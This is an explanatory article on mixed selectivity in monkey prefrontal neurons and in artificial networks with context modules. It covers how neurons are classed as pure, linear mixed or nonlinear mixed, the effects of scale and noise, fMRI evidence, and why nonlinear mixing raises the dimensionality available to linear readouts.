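# Mixed selectivity in prefrontal neurons and in artificial networks with context modules

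## Prefrontal neurons, context and the question about artificial networks

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its response depends on a combination of things, such as which object an animal sees and which task it is doing. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys have this property. Some artificial neural networks contain units that respond in a similar way, and researchers have cited this similarity as a sign that such networks work somewhat like the cortex.

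The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the frontal lobe, ahead of the areas that control movement. According to Miller (2000), its lateral part, on the outer side of each hemisphere, connects directly to the higher sensory and motor areas and indirectly to the limbic structures that process reward. Signals about an object in view, a planned movement and its likely reward can therefore converge there.

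Damage to the prefrontal cortex does the most harm when sensory information alone does not determine what to do. *Task-Specific Neural Activity in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (Asaad, Rainer and Miller, 2000) summarizes lesion studies in which monkeys could still look directly at a spot that had just flashed, but did worse when they first had to remember its position. People with prefrontal damage have trouble with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes every few minutes without announcement, so a card that belonged on one pile now belongs on another.

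### One object, two correct answers

In *Neural Activity in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex during Associative Learning* (Asaad, Rainer and Miller, 1998), two monkeys faced a small version of this problem. Each monkey stared at a dot on a screen. An object appeared there for half a second, and after a one-second delay two new dots appeared, one on the left and one on the right. The monkey had to make a saccade, a rapid eye movement, to one of them. A correct choice earned a few drops of apple juice.

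Each day the monkey saw two new objects, A and B. At first A might mean "look right" and B "look left". Once the monkey had learned these pairings, the experimenters swapped them without any signal, and the monkey had to discover the swap from not getting juice. It almost always got the first trial after a swap wrong. Within about 6 to 12 trials it was right 60 to 70 percent of the time, and by the end of the block it was right more than 80 percent of the time.

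| Object shown | Pairing in force | Correct saccade |
|---|---|---|
| A | original | right |
| B | original | left |
| A | reversed | left |
| B | reversed | right |

Each row is a condition, meaning one combination of the task's variables. The context is the rule, task or goal that determines how the animal should respond to a given stimulus. Here, the context is the current pairing. The animal needs to know both the object and the context to choose the movement.

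### From spikes to firing rates

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which a fine metal electrode can detect if its tip is close to the cell. In both experiments, Asaad and colleagues recorded from the lateral prefrontal cortex with an array of tungsten electrodes while the monkey worked. One electrode often picks up several cells at once, so they later sorted the spikes by shape and discarded recordings they could not separate cleanly. Each session yielded up to 18 neurons. They kept every well-isolated neuron they found rather than searching for cells that responded to the task, so the percentages below do not describe a hand-picked set.

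A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces in a time window divided by the window's length. Six spikes in 600 milliseconds, for example, is a rate of 10 spikes per second. The count varies from trial to trial even when the task stays the same, so experimenters average over many trials of each condition and then test whether the averages differ between conditions by more than chance would explain.

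Asaad and colleagues examined this question in 254 neurons in the 1998 experiment, analyzing the cue, the delay and the last quarter-second before the saccade separately. In 202 of these neurons, activity varied with the object, the saccade direction or both. It depended on the object alone in 96 cells and on the direction alone in 59. In 32 cells, the effects of object and direction added together. In 88, the response to a particular pairing of object and direction was not the sum of the two effects. For example, one cell fired most during the delay when the monkey had seen object A and was about to look left, and fired at the same lower level in the three other conditions. The four counts add up to more than 202 because a cell could fall into different classes during the cue and the delay.

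These classes are less clear-cut than the counts suggest. According to the paper, the cells varied along a continuum, which a statistical threshold split in two. The count of 88 was also probably too low, by the paper's own account, since testing more objects and directions might have revealed such an effect in more cells.

The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter tests. On correct trials, any two of object, pairing and direction determine the third. A cell that fires before every rightward saccade, whatever the object, follows one variable when described by object and direction. If the same cell is described by object and pairing, it responds to A under the original pairing and to B under the reversed one, which makes it entirely mixed. The 1998 test used object and direction, so its 88 cells are not a count of neurons that combined an object with a rule.

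### Cells that would not fit one job

The later experiment compared two tasks. The monkeys again saw two objects, but in some blocks of trials they had to make the saccade currently paired with the object, and in others they had to remember the object and then pick it out from two choices. The screen looked the same during the cue in both tasks. Of 305 neurons, Asaad and colleagues found 84 (27.5 percent) that distinguished the two objects more strongly in one task than in the other. Some responded clearly to an object in one task and hardly at all to the same object in the other. Because the tasks came in blocks, slow drift in the recordings could in principle imitate such an effect. The experimenters therefore ran each task at least twice per session and repeated their analyses on cells whose activity had stayed stable across the repeats. The results were the same.

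About half of the cells also fired at slightly different rates before any object appeared, depending on which task the monkey was about to do. In most neurons, though, task had a weaker influence than the object or the saccade, and usually raised or lowered the response they produced.

Other recordings found neurons that encoded the rule itself. *Single neurons in prefrontal cortex encode abstract rules* describes monkeys that judged whether two pictures were the same or different and could apply the current rule to pictures they had never seen. The most common kind of activity in the cells reflected the rule. In 2006 Mansouri and colleagues reported on monkeys doing a version of the card-sorting test, in which they matched a sample by colour or shape and had to work out the current rule from feedback. Looking back on those recordings in *Working Memory in the Service of Executive Control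 Functions*, Mansouri, Rosa and Atapour (2015) write that about 30 percent of the neurons near the principal sulcus, a groove in the lateral prefrontal cortex, represented the rule "independent of the other aspects of the task". This is good evidence that the cortex has a context signal that persists from one trial to the next, but it is not evidence of mixing, although accounts of mixed selectivity sometimes cite it alongside recordings that are.

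In *Task-Dependent Changes in Short-Term Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex*, Warden and Miller (2010) examined how the task affects the way prefrontal neurons encode remembered objects. Monkeys saw two objects in a row and had to remember both, in order. In recognition blocks they released a bar when a matching sequence appeared, and in recall blocks they reproduced the sequence by looking at the objects in turn. Although the demand on memory was the same, the neurons encoded the second object more strongly during recognition and the first more strongly during recall. Of the 248 neurons recorded while the monkeys switched between the two tasks, most carried information about both the task and the objects.

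These findings did not fit well with how physiologists had learned to describe neurons. In the older view, each cell responds to a particular feature of the world, which defines its function, and a population divides into groups of specialists. In *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) trace this view to the "neuron doctrine". It had worked well for the early visual cortex, but a prefrontal cell that fired for an object in one task might not respond to it in another, so the cell's function was hard to state simply. A cell's location also revealed little about its function, since Asaad and colleagues found the different kinds of cell interspersed throughout the recording area. According to Vaccari and colleagues, many researchers responded by presenting the rare cells that fit the older view as representative.

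The number of responsive cells was also a puzzle. In a typical experiment, about 30 percent of prefrontal neurons represent any given task variable, according to Stokes (2017), who cites earlier work by John Duncan and Earl Miller. When the two men defended such a result in 2000, sceptics scoffed and asked why the brain would give up so many cells to a single task, according to Medical Xpress' *How the brain is flexible enough for a complex world* (2024). In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) put the share at roughly 40 percent and argue that if all those cells were specialists, a monkey would run out of prefrontal cortex after learning two or three tasks. They find it more plausible that the same neurons take part in many tasks.

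For a long time, experiments could hardly test this because almost all physiologists trained their monkeys on only one problem, as Cromer (2010) pointed out. A neuron recorded during only one task will appear specialized for it. Cromer's monkeys switched at random between sorting cats from dogs and sorting two kinds of car.

The term "mixed selectivity" came after the observations it describes. Fusi and colleagues write that neurons that behave differently in different contexts have "a property we have termed 'mixed selectivity'". Vaccari and colleagues credit the term to Rigotti and colleagues, whose 2013 analysis of recordings from the recognition and recall tasks argued that these cells are useful. The term is still used loosely. Vaccari and colleagues reserve the unqualified term for cells whose responses are more than a sum of separate effects, while other writers also include cells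 whose responses are only such a sum. The new term also changed what counted as an explanation. Fusi and colleagues write that the activity of a single mixed neuron "doesn't mean anything by itself" and can be interpreted only together with the other neurons active at the same time.

### Artificial networks in brief

An artificial neural network is a program built from simple elements, or units, that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a fixed offset, and passes on the total. In most of the networks that matter here it also applies rectification: a negative total becomes zero, much as a firing rate cannot fall below zero. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, weights w₁, w₂ and an offset b, the unit's response is

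r = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

In a feedforward network, numbers pass one way, from input to output. In a recurrent network, units also feed back to each other, so activity at one moment depends on activity just before. A recurrent network can therefore keep information about an object through a delay, as the monkey must.

Designers usually make a network sensitive to context by adding an input that stands for the rule. The monkeys' reversal task needs only two inputs. Let a be 1 for object A and 0 for object B, and let c be 1 under the reversed pairing and 0 under the original one. A unit with both weights set to 1 and an offset of −1 computes max(0, a + c − 1). It responds with 1 to object A under the reversed pairing and with 0 in the other three conditions. Without rectification, its response would be a plain sum of an object part and a context part. A second unit, max(0, 1 − a − c),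 responds only to object B under the original pairing. The correct response is a leftward saccade in these two conditions only, so an output unit that chooses "left" whenever the two units' responses add up to more than one half is correct in all four conditions.

Designers rarely choose weights by hand like this. They start from random weights, compare the network's output with the correct answer, adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this many times. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues used this method to train single recurrent networks on 20 tasks at once, then examined how the tasks were distributed across the units.

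A network with a context input receives the rule on every trial, but the monkeys in the reversal task had to infer the pairing from the absence of expected juice.

### What a match would have to show

In 2019 Zeng and colleagues described a network with a context module, which receives a context signal and uses it to change how the network represents sensory features. They reported that units in the module showed mixed selectivity "similar to that found for real PFC [prefrontal cortex] neurons". How much we can learn about the brain from this result depends on which properties "similar" refers to.

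A resemblance between an artificial network and prefrontal cortex may mean only that some units respond like some neurons, which is easy to achieve. The unit max(0, a + c − 1) fires for object A under the reversed pairing, when the correct saccade is to the left. This matches the profile of the cell from 1998 that singled out object A and a leftward saccade. The unit needed only two weights and an offset, chosen in advance to give that result. In a network with hundreds of units, anyone looking for a resemblance will probably find one.

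A more demanding reading would require the network to match the population as a whole, with each kind of response in about the proportion found in the recordings and with effects of similar strength and variety. For the reversal task, the figures to reproduce would include the 96 object cells, the 59 direction cells, and the 88 cells whose responses exceeded a sum. A fair comparison would also have to apply the same test to units and neurons under comparable noise. If a unit responds identically on every repetition, even a tiny departure from a sum will be detectable, while a noisy neuron with the same departure would be classified as additive.

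The claim may instead be that mixing arises in the same way in both and serves the same function. Average firing rates cannot establish that, since networks with quite different wiring can produce the same averages. Changes over time provide better evidence. In the first few correct trials after a reversal, the neurons that Asaad and colleagues recorded began to distinguish the coming saccade about 700 milliseconds into the trial; by the fifteenth correct trial, they did so at about 250 milliseconds. A recurrent network can be tested for this shift, but a feedforward network that computes its answer in a single pass has no time course within a trial to compare. The origin of a network's mixing also matters. If the designer has built in a step that multiplies each unit's response by a context-dependent factor, mixed units will appear whether or not learning the task requires them.

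## How a single neuron is classed as pure, linear mixed or nonlinear mixed

Asaad and colleagues counted 32 cells in which the effects of object and saccade direction added together and 88 in which they did not. Counts like these come from comparing a cell's average firing rates with what a sum would predict. Researchers usually write the comparison as a two-factor model. If r_ij is a neuron's average firing rate for stimulus i in context j, then

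r_ij = m + a_i + b_j + g_ij.

Here m is the neuron's mean rate over all conditions. The stimulus effect a_i is the average response to stimulus i across contexts, minus m. The context effect b_j is the average response in context j across stimuli, minus m. The interaction g_ij is what remains of the response to stimulus i in context j after subtracting m, a_i and b_j. The stimulus effects sum to zero, as do the context effects, and the interaction terms sum to zero within each stimulus and within each context.

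A neuron's class depends on which terms in the model are zero. The model can fit any table of rates exactly, so a good fit alone doesn't identify the class. A neuron with pure selectivity has stimulus effects or context effects, but not both, and no interaction. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity has both effects and no interaction. Any neuron with a non-zero interaction has nonlinear mixed selectivity, whatever its other terms are.

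### A worked example

Take two imaginary neurons, two stimuli (A and B) and two contexts. The rates are in spikes per second.

| Neuron | A, context 1 | B, context 1 | A, context 2 | B, context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Doubling | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The additive neuron fires 5 spikes per second more for B than for A in both contexts. Subtracting one difference from the other gives (20 − 15) − (10 − 5) = 0, so the neuron is linear mixed. Many real cells behave this way. In *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, most cells that responded to both the position of a cue and the reward at stake kept a similar spatial preference at every reward level, but their baseline rate differed between levels.

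For the doubling neuron, the same subtraction gives (20 − 10) − (10 − 5) = 5, so it is nonlinear mixed. Its mean rate is 11.25, and each stimulus or context effect is 3.75 up or down. Adding the effects for B in context 2 to the mean gives 11.25 + 3.75 + 3.75 = 18.75, but the neuron fires at 20. The interaction term in that condition is therefore 1.25, a quarter of the difference of differences. The interaction terms in the other three conditions have the same size, but two are negative.

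### The response scale

The doubling neuron's rates also follow a simpler rule. They start at 5, double for B, and double again for context 2. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so in base 2 each doubling adds 1. The four rates become 2.32, 3.32, 3.32 and 4.32, and the difference of differences is 1 − 1 = 0, so the doubling neuron is linear mixed on the log scale. The additive neuron becomes nonlinear mixed on this scale, because its logarithms give an interaction of about −0.6.

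Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) revisit a 1978 argument by Geoff Loftus. An interaction is removable if the responses can be rescaled, without changing their order, so that they become a plain sum of the two factors' effects. A crossover interaction, in which B beats A in one context and loses to it in the other, is not removable, because no such rescaling can change which of two responses is larger. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified only four of 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* as nonremovable.

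Geneticists face the same difficulty when they study how genes and environments combine. According to *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, any nonlinear rescaling of additive data creates an interaction that can be detected with enough data. A gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another does so on every scale.

The obvious alternative to measuring a neuron's firing rate is to measure the total input that drives it. Because the relation between input and firing is curved, two effects that simply add in the input can look like an interaction in the firing rate. For example, the artificial unit max(0, a + c − 1) from the reversal task only adds its inputs, but rectification makes its output nonlinear mixed. *Buy three but get only two* describes the same problem for psychological measures.

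Which scale to use depends on the question. Firing rate is the natural scale for studying what a downstream neuron could compute from a weighted sum of these cells, because that neuron receives spikes, not their logarithms. The origin of an interaction makes no difference for this purpose. Studying how the recorded cell combines its own inputs also requires knowing its input-output curve, since a removable interaction may come entirely from that curve.

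The direction of the interactions can help show whether a rescaling of additive responses produced them. *The geometry of G × E* proves that a convex rescaling, one that gets steeper as values rise, can turn additive data only into interactions of one sign relative to the separate effects. If some cells respond to their preferred combination more strongly than a sum predicts and others less strongly, a single convex curve cannot explain them all, though a curve that steepens and then flattens could.

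### From spike counts to a class

A recording gives noisy spike counts rather than true averages, and the experimenter makes several choices before classifying a cell, including the time window for counting spikes. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, recorded from two monkeys that watched a white square flash, waited three seconds, and judged whether a second square appeared in the same place. The monkeys had to remember the first square and compare the second with it, so the order of the squares served as the context. The team averaged each cell's firing rate over the 500 milliseconds that a square stayed on the screen. A long window collects more spikes, but if a cell's interaction changes sign partway through, the opposite effects cancel.

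The next step is usually a two-way analysis of variance. It calculates an F statistic for each of three terms: the stimulus, the context and their interaction. The F statistic compares the variation that the term explains between conditions with the variation from trial to trial within a condition. The experimenter counts a term as non-zero if chance alone would produce an F that large in fewer than 5 percent of cases. Dang and colleagues called a cell nonlinear mixed if its interaction passed this threshold, linear mixed if only the two separate effects passed, and "classic" if only one of those two effects did.

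When a variable is continuous, regression is a natural alternative. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, analyzed neurons from monkeys that chose between two gambles, one shown on the left of a screen and one on the right. They modelled each neuron's rate as

rate = β₀ + β₁ · value + β₂ · side + β₃ · value · side,

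with side equal to 1 for left and −1 for right. The neuron's response then climbs with value at a slope of β₁ + β₃ on the left and β₁ − β₃ on the right. If β₃ is not zero, the slopes differ and there is an interaction.

Johnston and colleagues also checked the classes in two ways that rely less on a standard significance table. First, they shuffled each neuron's firing rates across trials 1,000 times and recorded how often the shuffled data gave a larger F than the real data. Second, they compared how well three models predicted trials left out of the fit: one with only noise, one with separate effects of value and side, and one that added the interaction. An interaction term that only fits noise makes those predictions worse. In each of the five reward-related brain regions they studied, the interaction model was best for at least a tenth of the neurons. This contradicted interpretations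 in the earlier literature, including some from their own group.

When hundreds of cells are tested, a 5 percent threshold produces many false alarms, so the total number of cells that pass is more informative than any single cell's label. Dang and colleagues found a significant interaction in 29 of 654 cells from the parietal cortex, an area further back in the brain. About 33 would be expected to pass by chance if none of those cells had an interaction. In the prefrontal cortex, 35 of 404 cells passed, against about 20 expected by chance.

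Testing each cell in several windows further increases the chance of a false positive. With four independent windows and a threshold of 0.05, a cell with no interaction has a 19 percent chance of passing at least once. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0125 here. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

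Both problems are worse in animals that move freely. In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in the mouse hippocampus against 17 behavioural variables. They accepted a link only if its p-value was below 0.001 and it reached a minimum strength. Of the cells that responded to any variable, 19 percent appeared to respond to two or more. But many of the variables are correlated, such as speed and running, so a cell that responds to one will seem to respond to the other. When the team accounted for these correlations, a large fraction of the apparent mixing disappeared. Monkey experiments avoid much of this problem by showing every stimulus in every context, although alertness or small movements may still differ between tasks.

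*Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training* (Dang, Jaffe and colleagues, 2020) tested whether each neuron's baseline firing rate changed over the session and kept only the stable stretch of trials, to guard against slow drift in the recordings. This shortened the data for fewer than 10 percent of neurons.

### How noise and firing limits change the class

The number of trials matters more for detecting an interaction than for detecting the separate effects. Suppose the variance of the doubling neuron's spike counts equals their mean, as in a Poisson process. In a 500-millisecond window, its average counts are 2.5, 5, 5 and 10, so the difference of differences is 2.5 spikes. The corresponding contrast for the stimulus, or for the context, is 7.5 spikes, three times as large, with the same noise. With 12 trials per condition, the test would nearly always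 detect the two separate effects but would detect the interaction a little less than half the time. With six trials, it would detect the interaction about a quarter of the time. Whenever the test missed the interaction, the neuron would be classed as linear mixed.

These numbers are realistic. The 2020 study by Dang and colleagues required at least 12 correct trials for each pairing of first and second stimulus, and the 2022 study required at least six matching trials for each location. Both used more than two stimuli, so the calculation differs, but a weak interaction is still easy to miss.

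Limits on firing can change a neuron's class even with unlimited trials. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, discuss floor and ceiling effects among the reasons interactions appear or vanish, and neurons have both. The floor is zero, so inputs whose sum stays below the firing threshold do not change the rate. A ceiling can create an interaction. If a neuron cannot exceed 20 spikes per second and its inputs would otherwise drive it to 10, 20, 20 and 30, it fires at 10, 20, 20 and 20, which gives an interaction of −10. A ceiling can also hide an interaction. If the doubling neuron could not exceed 15, its rates would be 5, 10, 10 and 15, which show no interaction.

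Analysis of variance assumes that responses vary equally in all conditions, but spike counts usually vary more when their average is high. This matters little if every condition has the same number of trials. Otherwise, the test finds too many interactions if the most variable condition has the fewest trials, and too few if it has the most. The textbook remedy for Poisson-like counts is to take their square roots, which makes the variances nearly equal but also changes the scale. The additive neuron's rates of 5, 10, 15 and 20 become 2.24, 3.16, 3.87 and 4.47, which are no longer additive. Subtracting a neuron's overall mean and dividing by its standard deviation, as Johnston and colleagues did, is harmless because it rescales all responses equally.

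Background firing can also affect the test. In simulations from *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans*, the F statistic fell at first and then stayed fairly stable as a neuron's baseline increased from 0.5 to 5 spikes per second with its tuning unchanged. Two cells with equally strong tuning can therefore get different F values.

### Different interactions under one label

A significant interaction shows only that a sum fails. Neurons that behave quite differently pass the same test:

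| Kind of interaction | A, context 1 | B, context 1 | A, context 2 | B, context 2 | Interaction, spikes/s | Interaction, log₂ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed gain | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Reversed preference | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Single conjunction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 2 |

The doubling neuron has a changed gain: it prefers B in both contexts but responds twice as strongly to each stimulus in context 2. Taking the logarithm of its responses removes the interaction between stimulus and context. The context module of Zeng and colleagues multiplies each unit's response by a context-specific gain, so a unit that distinguishes the stimuli will count as nonlinear mixed if its gain differs between contexts.

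The neuron with a reversed preference fires more for B in context 1 and more for A in context 2. No order-preserving rescaling can remove this interaction. The single-conjunction neuron fires more in one condition than in the other three, like the cell from 1998 that fired for object A before a leftward saccade. Wagenmakers and colleagues call this pattern "borderline nonremovable". Its interaction remains under every order-preserving rescaling only if the three low responses are exactly equal, and failing to find a difference between them does not prove that they are.

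The interaction accounts for about 5 percent of the variance between conditions in the changed-gain neuron, a third in the single-conjunction neuron, and all of it in the neuron with the reversed preference. Under the Poisson assumption, a test with 12 trials per condition would almost always detect the single conjunction but would miss the changed gain more than half the time. A count of "nonlinear" cells therefore overrepresents conjunctions and reversals, because many cells with modest gain changes are classed as linear.

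Telling a gain from other changes takes more than two stimuli. *Multiplicative and additive modulation of neuronal tuning with population activity* (2017) describes a suitable fit. For each neuron, the response to stimulus θ in one state is a multiple of its response in the other state plus a constant:

f_high(θ) = g · f_low(θ) + s.

The multiplier g here is a gain, not the interaction term above. A g other than 1 means the gain changed, and a non-zero s means the baseline shifted. With only two stimuli, the equation fits any neuron that responds differently to them in the low state, so testing it takes at least three. For example, rates of 5, 10 and 15 that become 10, 20 and 30 fit a gain of 2. If they become 10, 20 and 10 instead, no combination of gain and baseline shift fits.

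Johnston and colleagues made a similar distinction by comparing each neuron's preferred value, the one that drove it most strongly, on the left and on the right. A gain changes only the size of the response, so the preferred value stays the same. In a neuron with what they call complex nonlinear encoding, the preferred value shifts.

Papers also differ on what to call the neuron with the reversed preference. Its average response is 15 for each stimulus and 15 in each context, so the interaction is its only non-zero term. Dang and colleagues would call it nonlinear mixed. *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* uses a task of matching a test image's category to that of an earlier sample, and classes a cell with only an interaction as purely selective for match or nonmatch. Both labels fit the same firing rates because "match" is the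 name for one combination of the two categories, just as saccade direction in the reversal task is a combination of object and pairing.

*Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* counts a cell as mixed only if it has both separate effects and an interaction, and classes cells with two separate effects and no interaction as "pure working memory". *Multidimensional Neural Selectivity in the Primate Amygdala* calls a cell "mixed" only if it has an interaction and no separate effects, which was true of 11 of 308 neurons (3.6 percent). Another 51 had an interaction and at least one separate effect, so a definition based on the interaction alone would class 62 neurons (20 percent) as nonlinear mixed.

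### When one measurement covers many neurons

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, and each of its small volumes, or voxels, pools the activity of many thousands of neurons, which can change the apparent class. If the neuron with the reversed preference (10, 20, 20, 10) shares a voxel with one that has the opposite pattern (20, 10, 10, 20), their summed rate is 30 in every condition, so the pair looks unselective although both cells are strongly nonlinear. A voxel that holds some pure stimulus cells and some pure context cells will look linear mixed although no neuron in it is. Mistaking additive neurons for nonlinear ones is harder, because a sum of additive responses is always additive. If the blood signal tracks neural activity linearly, an interaction in a voxel must come from neurons that have one.

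Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, looked for such interactions in 13 people. The participants saw blocks of ten pictures from one of eight categories, such as cats, chairs or faces. In one task, they pressed a button if a picture from another category appeared. In the other, they pressed it if the same picture appeared twice in a row. The analysis left out blocks that called for a response, so the remaining blocks looked the same in both tasks.

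To find an interaction spread across many voxels, Taylor and Xu subtracted the response pattern for one category from the pattern for another, separately in each task. If category and task effects simply add, the task effect cancels, and the difference between cats and chairs, for example, is the same in both tasks. They then trained a classifier to identify the task from this difference. They also did the reverse, classifying category from differences between tasks, and averaged the results. Accuracy above chance means that the effects do not simply add.

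The classifier beat chance in one region on the underside of the visual cortex and in several along a groove in the parietal lobe. In the strongest region, eight of the 13 participants showed the effect individually. The effect was much weaker than the separate effects of category and task, and most of the regions showed no significant interaction. Taylor and Xu could not tell whether there were few nonlinear neurons there or whether cells with different preferences had cancelled each other out.

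They also considered whether the blood signal might respond nonlinearly to neural activity and so produce interactions from cells that respond additively. Against this, they point to four regions that distinguished both category and task without a significant interaction. However, in three of those regions, five or six participants did show the interaction individually, which weakens the argument.

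The method also cannot detect every kind of interaction. Before the analysis, Taylor and Xu rescaled the voxel values in each region and block to a common mean and spread, to remove overall differences in response strength. If a task multiplied every voxel in a region by the same gain, this step would erase the change. Changes in the pattern across voxels remain, and these took two forms. In the visual regions, categories with similar patterns in one task also had similar patterns in the other, as if the whole arrangement had shifted or rotated. In the parietal regions, the similarities between categories changed with the task.

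*Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* reports that the effects of task and stimulus were even closer to additive. In every network tested, including the frontal and parietal regions that become active in many demanding tasks, the measured effect of changing both together was at least 95 percent of the sum of the effects of changing each alone. A population of strongly nonlinear neurons with varied preferences could produce the same figure, because the neurons' interaction effects would largely cancel within each voxel.

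## What nonlinear mixing lets a population of neurons do

A neuron downstream of the prefrontal cortex receives input from many cells, so what it can compute depends on their joint activity. The population pattern in a condition is the list of firing rates of all the recorded neurons. With three neurons, each pattern is a point in a space with three axes, one for each neuron's rate. With 300 neurons, the space has 300 axes and the geometry works the same way.

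The simplest model of the downstream neuron is a linear readout, which compares a weighted sum of the firing rates with a threshold. The weights and the threshold define a flat boundary in the space of patterns, and the readout gives a different answer on each side. Fusi and colleagues regard linear readout as a conservative test of what the brain can use. They point out that the retina already holds all the information needed to recognize an object, but extracting it takes the elaborate circuits of the visual system.

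### The exclusive-or problem

In the reversal task, the monkey should look right when exactly one of two statements is true: the object is A, or the pairing is reversed. Logicians call this relation exclusive-or. Take four imaginary neurons with these rates, in spikes per second:

| Condition | Object neuron | Pairing neuron | Linear mixed neuron | Conjunction neuron | Correct saccade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
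| B, original | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | left |
| A, original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | right |
| B, reversed | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | right |
| A, reversed | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 | left |

No linear readout of the object, pairing and linear mixed neurons can solve the task. Each of these neurons has the same total rate over the two "right" conditions as over the two "left" conditions (10, 10 and 20 respectively). The readout's weighted sums therefore have equal totals too, whatever the weights. But solving the task requires both "right" sums to be above the threshold and both "left" sums below it, which would make the "right" total larger. Adding more neurons of this kind does not help, because the totals are equal for every neuron without an interaction. Geometrically, the four patterns are the corners of a parallelogram, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

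The conjunction neuron removes the obstacle, since its rates total 0 in the "right" conditions and 10 in the "left" ones. If a readout gives the object and pairing neurons weights of 1 and the conjunction neuron a weight of −2, the weighted sums are 0, 10, 10 and 0, in the order of the table, and a threshold of 5 gives the correct saccade in all four conditions. The three neurons' firing rates in the four conditions form the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any set of these corners from the rest. A linear readout can therefore implement all 16 ways of assigning the four conditions to two answers. With only additive neurons it can implement 14, all except exclusive-or and its negation.

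A modest gain change is enough to make the task solvable. A doubling neuron, with rates of 5, 10, 10 and 20 down the table, can replace the more selective conjunction neuron if the weights are 3, 3 and −4 and the threshold is −15. The weighted sums again lie 5 away from the threshold, but the larger weights also magnify noise. If each neuron has independent noise of the same size, the noise in the sum is about 2.4 times as large as before, which makes the readout less reliable.

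All this assumes a linear readout. A downstream neuron whose dendrites combine their inputs nonlinearly could do some of the mixing itself.

### How many dimensions a population can have

Dimensionality is the number of independent directions needed to describe the population patterns of all conditions. Fusi and colleagues define it as the rank of a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per condition. The parallelogram has two dimensions and the tetrahedron has three if the patterns' offset from zero is not counted. Some definitions add one for this offset, which gives the tetrahedron four dimensions and makes the maximum dimensionality equal to the number of conditions.

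Suppose an experiment has two variables with k values each, giving k² conditions. Neurons selective for only one variable can contribute at most k − 1 dimensions for each variable, and the offset adds one more, for a total of 2k − 1. Linear mixed neurons add no dimensions, because their responses are sums of the same effects. The remaining (k − 1)² dimensions can come only from interactions between the variables. With ten objects and ten rules, a population of additive neurons reaches at most 19 of 100 dimensions, however many neurons it has. With two objects and two pairings, only one dimension is missing, which is why a single neuron was enough.

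The neurons must also have different interactions to supply the other 81 dimensions. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, point out that if the nonlinear part of the response is the same in every neuron, recording more neurons will not raise the dimensionality further. They also note that dimensionality, unlike a single neuron's class, does not depend on which variables the experimenter uses to describe the conditions.

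### Estimating dimensionality from recordings

In real data, errors in the estimated firing rates push patterns off any plane they truly lie in, so the rank of the matrix usually comes out at its maximum. Rigotti and colleagues avoided this in 2013 by measuring what a linear readout could do. They considered every way of dividing the conditions into two groups, and estimated how many of these classifications a readout could learn on some trials and still perform on others. If that number is N_c, the estimated dimensionality is

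d = log₂ N_c.

Testing on new trials matters because a boundary fitted to the noise in one set of trials will fail on the next. With c conditions there are 2^c possible classifications, so a readout that can implement them all gives d = c. The tetrahedron in the example gives d = log₂ 16 = 4, from its three directions plus the offset.

The measure d is best understood as how flexible a linear readout can be. Below its maximum, it does not equal the number of directions the patterns span. The parallelogram spans two directions, or three dimensions with the offset, but without noise its d is log₂ 14, or about 3.8. The gap can be much larger with more conditions. By a standard counting formula, 24 patterns that span only 11 directions allow 2²³ classifications if they have no special alignment. Their d would be 23, one less than if they spanned all 23 possible directions. In practice, noise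 and regular arrangements of the patterns reduce the number of classifications.

Other methods measure how far the patterns spread. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Researchers may count the components needed to explain, say, 90 percent of the variance. Alternatively they calculate the participation ratio, which is

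(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one component. It equals the number of components if they all have the same variance, and falls towards 1 as a single component dominates.

For the object, pairing and conjunction neurons, the three components explain 58, 36 and 6 percent of the variance. The same four patterns therefore have different dimensionalities depending on the estimator:

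| Estimator | Result |
|---|---|
| Components needed for 90 percent of variance | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 2.1 |
| Directions spanned | 3 |
| d = log₂ N_c | 4 |

The component with 6 percent of the variance makes exclusive-or possible, but a variance criterion can easily discard it. A direction's usefulness to a readout depends on the spread relative to the noise in that direction, not on the spread alone. Fusi and colleagues give an example in which three neurons share strong noise that raises and lowers their rates together. The conditions differ along other directions, so a readout can separate them almost perfectly. A method that keeps only components larger than the biggest noise component would miss these differences.

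The number of conditions can be uncertain. If every three neighbouring directions in an experiment with 27 reaching targets evoke nearly the same response, Fusi and colleagues put the maximum number of dimensions at about nine, rather than the apparent 27.

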